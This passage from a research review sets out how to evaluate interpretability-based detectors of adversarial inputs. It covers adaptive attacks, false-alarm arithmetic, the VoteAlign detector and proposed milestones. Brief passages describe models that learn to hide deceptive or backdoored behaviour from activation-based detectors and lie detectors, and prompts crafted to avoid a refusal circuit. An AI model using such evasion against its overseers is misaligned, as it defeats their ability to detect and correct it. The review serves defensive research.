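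Johnston and colleagues compared the performance of different detectors across tasks and layers. Two detectors that read activations had a correlation of 0.97, and one of them had a correlation of 0.99 with a detector based on sparse-autoencoder features. The correlation fell to 0.60 for a detector based on estimated causal effects. They infer that most methods based on activations draw the same distinctions, but these correlations show only that the methods do well on the same tasks. Two detectors with equal AUCs can still miss different inputs, so the correlations can't replace ρ in the formula.

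In one study, combining activations and estimated causal effects into one list for a single detector did not improve detection. Running a separate detector on each could give a different result. Keenan and colleagues expect their method to work well alongside detectors that use activations, but leave measuring the overlap to future work.

Independence on ordinary attacks is also weak evidence of how the detectors will perform against an attacker who targets both. He can search for the few inputs that both miss, so the outcome depends on whether he can find any. The attacker in Wen and colleagues' test targeted only the probe. A fair test would also give him access to the text classifier and enough computing time to attack both together.

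A partly informed attacker would first have to find an image that fools f and his own copies of both detectors, which may be the main obstacle. Once he has such an image, the second detector might add little protection. If his images evaded each real detector 84 per cent of the time, as in one of Carlini and Wagner's tests, and the two outcomes were independent, 71 per cent would evade both.

### Finding and repairing weaknesses before release

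Developers can also use interpretability to improve f itself, which leaves no detector for the attacker to study and no parameters to keep secret. *Toward Transparent AI* prioritises this kind of work and recommends that future research emphasise diagnostics, debugging, adversaries and benchmarks. Improving f also suits models with published weights, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove a detector but can't undo a change to the weights as easily.

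Liu and colleagues describe several model repairs based on explanations. Attribution maps suggested that image classifiers rely too much on texture, so one group built a filter that removes texture-rich regions while the network runs. Another group noticed that adversarial training smooths the filters in a network's convolutional layers, so they averaged neighbouring weights in the filters of other networks to make those more robust too. In a spam detector, an explanation might show that the model relies on details a spammer can easily change, and the developer could then retrain it without those details.

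For language models, the nearest equivalent is removing knowledge that an attacker wants. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, which uses a sparse autoencoder to find features related to a forbidden topic. It then locates the weights that write those features and reverses the features' contribution to these weights. The edited model answers questions on the topic at close to chance and keeps its general abilities, so a successful jailbreak would get a poor answer. Barez and colleagues warn that some prompts may still recover part of the removed knowledge.

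Causal explanations may be more useful for these edits than for screening inputs, since a developer making edits has time to check the explanations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that two features can respond to similar examples and still have different effects on the output. A developer who chooses which features to edit from those examples alone could therefore damage the wrong part of the model. The SHIFT method chooses its edits using a graph of causal links between features.

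Developers also have to find the weaknesses. *Toward Transparent AI* argues that methods tied to a fixed dataset can only show how the model behaves on that kind of data, and favours generating new inputs that make the model fail. The Alignment Project seeks research on the similar problem of finding contexts in which a language model would behave maliciously, before users encounter them. It wants researchers to extend a method of searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature.

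The main objection is that a developer has to find every important weakness, while an attacker needs only one. Liu and colleagues describe a related limit of attribution maps, which is that a strange map can reveal a vulnerability but a sensible map can't rule one out. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, although there may be one in the rest. They recommend that teams reporting such results state how much of the model they examined.

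Publishing the analysis can also help attackers. An attacker who has access to the model and knows which circuit recognises dangerous requests could write prompts that avoid activating it. Other repairs do not require interpretability. Barez and colleagues cite language models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had filtered information about biological threats out of the training data. The models remained resistant after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material.

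### Disagreements about priorities

The proposals differ on whether people need to understand an explanation. In *Toward Transparent AI*, an interpretability method has to describe a model in terms that people understand, and its value depends on whether engineers can use it to predict and fix failures. Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't require explanations that people understand, which makes it easier to automate, but an alarm doesn't show the developer what to repair. Keenan and colleagues suggest examining flagged cases with other interpretability methods to find out.

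Liu and colleagues want explanation methods to become more stable and faithful before anyone relies on them against attackers, and see models that are interpretable by design as a further goal. *Toward Transparent AI* gives more weight to practical tests on large models, and warns that researchers too often present a method's best cases or treat a plausible explanation as a proven one.

The Alignment Project focuses mostly on a different adversary, a model that deceives its own developers. One of its questions is whether lie detectors become less effective when developers train models against them. The same question applies to any plan to train a model together with its explanations, because the model could learn to produce normal-looking activations while giving wrong answers. Keenan and colleagues' test of a backdoored model shows that training can hide a difference in activations from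 several detectors. *Learning to Verify* avoids this risk by leaving the classifier unchanged.

Barez and colleagues are more cautious about how much to invest in this research. They want funders to estimate how much safety a large interpretability project would add compared with other uses of the same money, such as behavioural tests or safety training. They also cite a finding that automated agents investigating models with current tools for reading a model's internals, including activation oracles, had no clear advantage over agents that only observed the models' behaviour.

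## What would count as progress

Only a test that a detector could fail can show whether it withstands informed attackers. Carlini and colleagues argue that, for any kind of defence, a claim of robustness without a stated threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A convincing test would state a threat model, give results at each level of attacker knowledge, fix the false-positive rate, limit the attacker's attempts and pay attackers who succeed. No published test of an explanation-based detector appears to do all of this.

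### What each condition prevents

A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, what he knows and what he may change. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* points out that an attacker without constraints can typically get past any defence, so the threat model has to limit him. Anyone trying to refute a claim about a defence has to stay within the same limits. If a builder claims only that a defence withstands changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues would not count success with another kind of change as breaking it, though they would still call the finding useful.

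The builder also has to finish the design before the attack begins. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, and compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. A builder who repairs the detector afterwards has to test the repaired detector against a new attack.

Reporting results at each level of attacker knowledge keeps a builder from presenting the easiest case as the overall result, and shows how much the detector's performance depends on secrecy. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) supplements the usual white-box test with a "translucent-box" test, in which the attacker knows the architecture and the training process. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) measures nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers of varying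 strength, which gives a curve instead of a single point. A study of detectors could draw a similar curve by giving the attacker 1, 10 and 100 per cent of the detector's training data.

The false-positive rate has to be the same at every level of attacker knowledge, and the builder has to set the threshold before seeing the test attacks. Otherwise the builder can raise the detection rate by rejecting more ordinary inputs. The test also has to limit the number of attempts, because a detector that stops nearly every attempt may still fail against someone who can try a hundred times. The results should include the attacker's success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts, and whether the attacker saw the detector's decision each time.

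Paying outsiders to attack a detector addresses a conflict of interest. Builders usually test their own detectors, and Carlini and colleagues ask them to change their mindset completely and try as hard as they can to show that the defence doesn't work. An outsider who is paid only for succeeding already has that aim. People may also find attacks that programs miss. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, judged that manual attacks on language models still beat automated ones at finding the worst case. Automated attackers have improved since then, so a prize should be open to them too.

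### Thirteen defences that had passed their own tests

These conditions apply even to a detector whose builders have already tried an adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of them had been tested with an adaptive attack, compared with a third of the defences that researchers re-examined in 2018 and almost none of those re-examined in 2017.

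Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defenses, each under its own threat model. They contacted the team behind each one, and twelve replied and confirmed that the results were accurate. The successful attacks used well-known tools and were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers, so the teams could have found these weaknesses themselves.

One of the thirteen defences, which trains a separate detector for each class on attacked images, looked sound enough that Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. Its builders had tested it by attacking the whole system, but their attack used part of its budget to fool detectors that did not affect the decision. A better-targeted attack cut the share of images that the system handled correctly from 30 to 11 per cent, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

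Another detector checks whether a prediction stays stable under random noise and how hard it is to change. Its developers tested it with an attack that combined four goals in one formula, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one goal had outweighed the others. Their simpler attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero without setting off the detector. Vardhan and colleagues may have had a similar problem when they failed to mislead all five of ExAD's explanation methods at once, so their failure is weak evidence that ExAD is robust.

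Tramèr and colleagues warn against reusing their attacks as a standard test, because somebody can always build a useless defence that happens to stop a given attack. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) qualifies that conclusion by testing a search tool on 24 defences. For ten models, the tool produced 3.0 to 50.8 per cent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the standard automated suite, and it did about as well or better on the rest. But the study compares one automated tool with another, so it doesn't show that a tool can replace an expert who has studied the defence.

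### Telling a failed attack from a real defence

An attack can fail because no adversarial input exists or because it searched badly. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a defence published at a top computer security conference. The classifier was right on 92 per cent of ordinary images. When he ran the paper's own attack, accuracy on a sample rose to 100 per cent, so the attack was clearly not working. After he changed one character of the code, accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

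Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such clues into six automatic checks.

| Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | The search has no direction to follow |
| The loss changes a lot when the input hardly changes | The direction is unreliable |
| The search found a successful image but returned a failed one | The attack code has a bug |
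| The attack was still improving when it stopped | It needed more steps or a different step size |
| The image fools a stand-in but not the defended system | The attack ignored part of the defence |
| The attack fails even with no limit on changes | The search is stuck, since a successful image must exist |

They found the bug in versions of PGD in the four most widely used Python libraries for making adversarial images. They then applied the checks to seven defences, using 100 images for each. Other researchers had already shown that the original tests of six were faulty. In those tests, the six defences handled between 32 and 95 per cent of images correctly. After they repaired the attacks, the range fell to between 0 and 9 per cent. The seventh defence, a detector that treats "adversarial" as an extra class, fell from 75 to 3 per cent. The checks gave no warnings for two models with sound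 evaluations, one of which was right on 48 per cent of attacked images.

A test that raises no warnings can still miss a stronger attack, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, a program can pass its software tests and still have bugs.

The fifth warning needs care in a gray-box test. A partly informed attacker has to practise on a copy of the detector, so an image that fools the copy but not the real detector may show that hiding the parameters protects it. The tester can check by rerunning the same attack with the real parameters. If the attack now succeeds, hiding the parameters was what stopped it. If it still fails, the detector may be robust or the attack may be weak, and the other warnings become relevant.

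Carlini and colleagues suggest further checks that need little extra work. An attack with many steps should beat a single-step one, and its success should approach 100 per cent as the budget grows. GraphRectify's results fail the first check, since its longest attack was the easiest to detect. The tester should also count an image as safe only if it survives every attack. If one attack gets 60 of 100 images past a detector and another gets 50, an attacker who can use both will succeed on at least 60 images, and on all 100 if the two attacks fail on different ones.

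The choice of attack software also matters. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which compares attack implementations under a standard protocol and publishes a leaderboard of those that best reveal a model's worst case.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial. The table starts with the rates that Tao and colleagues reported for AmI, then keeps the detection rate at 94 per cent and lowers the false-positive rate.

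| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.91% | 94 | 99,090 | 1,054 |
| 1% | 94 | 9,999 | 106 |
| 0.05% | 94 | 500 | 5 |

If a reviewer needs one minute for each alarm, the first detector creates about 1,650 hours of work and the last about ten. Both catch the same 94 attacks. In general, if a share π of inputs is adversarial, and T and F are the true-positive and false-positive rates, the share of alarms that are real is

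πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

In this example, the false-positive rate F would have to be about 0.0094 per cent for half the alarms to be real. A detector for rare attacks therefore needs a false-positive rate about as small as the share of attacks in its traffic.

Many tests include too few ordinary inputs to support such a rate. If n independent inputs cause no false alarm, the true rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as the p that solves

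(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is roughly 3/n. A perfect result on 1,000 images supports only a claim that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. A claim of 0.05 per cent needs about 6,000 images with no false alarm, and more if there are any.

### VoteAlign: a detector built for few false alarms

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, November 2026) aims to lower false alarms without missing more attacks. Its detector protects CLIP, a model that recognises an image by comparing it with written class names. Three small functions score activations from up to three of CLIP's layers, and the detector averages the scores. It rejects an image only if the average exceeds a threshold and a separate linear classifier also flags the image.

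Wan and Yang set the threshold on 50,000 ordinary images, using a rule that leaves at most a 5 per cent chance that the actual false-positive rate exceeds 0.1 per cent, provided that later images come from the same population. On another 100,000 ordinary images, VoteAlign raised 27 false alarms. It caught all but one of 3,066 successful PGD attacks (99.97 per cent). The best older detector, TTP, raised 89 false alarms and caught 95.56 per cent of the attacks. In the example with a million inputs, VoteAlign would catch about 100 attacks and raise about 270 false alarms at its measured rates.

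VoteAlign's detection rate was between 99.48 and 100 per cent on five attack settings, but four of these are versions of PGD, and all five allowed each pixel to change by at most 3 of 255 levels. More importantly, the attackers had CLIP's weights but targeted only CLIP and made no attempt to avoid detection, so the results don't show how well VoteAlign would detect attacks by someone who knew its design. Its scoring functions have usable gradients, so an informed attacker could optimize against them directly.

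The experiments also show why a false-positive rate should be measured on the kind of input a detector will receive. GeoLID, one of the older detectors, wrongly flagged 57 per cent of ordinary satellite photographs when its threshold was set on everyday photographs. Resetting the threshold on satellite photographs lowered this to 0.2 per cent, but the detection rate fell from 84 to 29 per cent. VoteAlign raised no false alarms on the same 2,000 satellite photographs, which by the rule above supports a false-positive rate below 0.15 per cent.

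### The missing control

VoteAlign uses activations without interpreting them, which makes it harder to show that the explanations in an explanation-based detector improve detection. If a detector that uses attribution maps catches 95 per cent of attacks, the maps may be responsible, but so may the thousands of labelled attacks in its training set or the addition of another network. To separate these causes, researchers need to train a detector of the same size on the same data, with the same effort, but without explanations.

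Three versions of this control would answer different questions.

| Control detector | What a better result from the explanation-based detector would suggest |
|---|---|
| Same size, reads the raw input | Looking inside f helps |
| Same size, reads raw activations | The explanation adds something to the activations |
| Same design, with shuffled attributions or randomly chosen neurons | The content of the explanation matters, not just the extra processing |

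Published comparisons cover only parts of this. X-Ensemble's raw-image network resembles the first control, but AmI's builders never ran the third.

Wan and Yang matched their controls for size. Based on the layer sizes they give, VoteAlign's three scoring functions have about 199,000 adjustable numbers in total, and the single network they compared it with has about 198,000. Over five training runs, VoteAlign missed an average of 1.2 attacks out of 3,066, and the single network missed 2.0, with about one false alarm fewer. VoteAlign's scoring functions also received three times as many training updates. None of these detectors uses an explanation, but the comparison shows that a method's advantage can look small when the control is fair.

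A control can also reverse the apparent conclusion. In all eight direct comparisons in *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far got a higher AUC without activation signatures, the part of their method that comes from interpretability. If they had reported results only for the full method, readers might have credited the signatures with its success.

Removing parts of a defence is useful for the same reason. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, randomly deletes pixels and rebuilds the image before classifying it. Their best attack reduced its accuracy to 15 per cent. The underlying network, attacked without the rebuilding step, was still about 10 per cent accurate, so most of the remaining robustness seems to have come from the network's training.

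A fair test also needs an attack designed against the control. If the tester reuses inputs designed to evade only the explanation-based detector, the control has an unfair advantage. Vashagh and Razavi-Far avoided this by attacking each detector through its own score.

### Other software, attacks and models

The detector AmI's decisions changed with the operating system and software framework, so a detector should give similar results in at least two such set-ups. Ma and Ye want evaluations to cover such changes and to report both missed attacks and false alarms. Carlini and colleagues ask builders to release the exact model they tested, with a one-line command that runs the whole defence. Researchers who re-evaluated published defences in an earlier study spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

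Tests on unseen attacks should include attacks of a different kind. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their verifier on PGD. It did about as well against two new attacks with the same limit per pixel, but it missed nearly all the ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Researchers who test a detector on an unseen model should also report how much of the detector had to be retrained. VoteAlign did well on a second version of CLIP, with 10 false alarms in 100,000 images, but Wan and Yang had fitted new scoring functions and a new linear classifier to that version.

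Builders should measure a defence's computing time on stated hardware. VoteAlign adds 2.62 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor, 37.5 per cent less than TTP. A slow defence can also look more robust than it is, because testers don't have enough computing time to attack it thoroughly. Adversarial training for one version of ME-Net would have taken about ten years of processor time, so Tramèr and colleagues did not test that combination.

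Language models make several of these conditions harder to meet. Rando and colleagues point out that harm has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. A filter that resembles the judge can score almost perfectly because both miss the same prompts. Companies may also change a model without announcing it, so nobody can repeat the test. Carlini says in his talk that he can assess an image defence in two days, but doubts that anyone knows how to do this for a language model.

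Rando and colleagues recommend narrow, formally defined problems when the aim is scientific understanding. They also report the opposing view that artificial limits would take researchers away from the security problems that matter. A reasonable compromise is to test a detector on prompt injection where a program can check the result, such as whether the assistant sent a particular email. Using an open-weight model would let others repeat the test on the same version.

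### Milestones

The milestones below are original to this reference, and their exact thresholds are a matter of judgement. All assume a false-positive rate of at most 0.1 per cent and a comparison with the three controls above, with the attacker targeting each control directly.

| Milestone | Attacker | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A useful signal | Knows f, unaware of the detector | Misses at most half as many attacks as the best control |
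| 2. A general signal | The same, using new kinds of attack on new models | Keeps this advantage when another team repeats the test in different software |
| 3. Resistance to copying | Knows f and the detector's design, and trains copies | Stops at least half of single attempts, and more than any control |
| 4. Resistance to persistence | The same, with ten attempts per target, sight of each decision and payment for success | At least half the targets remain unbroken |
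| 5. A small secret | Knows everything except a secret that the defender can replace | Meets milestone 4 and keeps at least nine tenths of its detection rate against unaware attackers |

The first milestone is only possible with attacks that the controls often miss. VoteAlign missed so few PGD images that halving the number would mean almost nothing. Faint ℓ2 attacks are a better place to start because X-Ensemble's attribution maps helped most against them. However, its published scores do not show how it performs at such a low false-positive rate.

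For the third milestone, the attacker may use whichever attack works best, including an ordinary one that ignores the detector. Activation watermarking's detection rate is therefore the lower of its two figures, 32 per cent, which is too low even at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. MTK did better against fully informed attackers, but at a target false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

The fourth milestone is much stricter than the third. If attempts were independent, the detector would have to stop about 93 per cent of them to leave half the targets unbroken after ten attempts each.

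The fifth allows only small, replaceable secrets, the kind Carlini and colleagues accept. The key in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* is meant to be such a secret, and the paper's threat model lets the attacker guess the key and observe the model. A stricter test would publish the key, let attackers build inputs with it, and then switch to a new one. If those inputs still succeed, changing the key gives the defender little protection.
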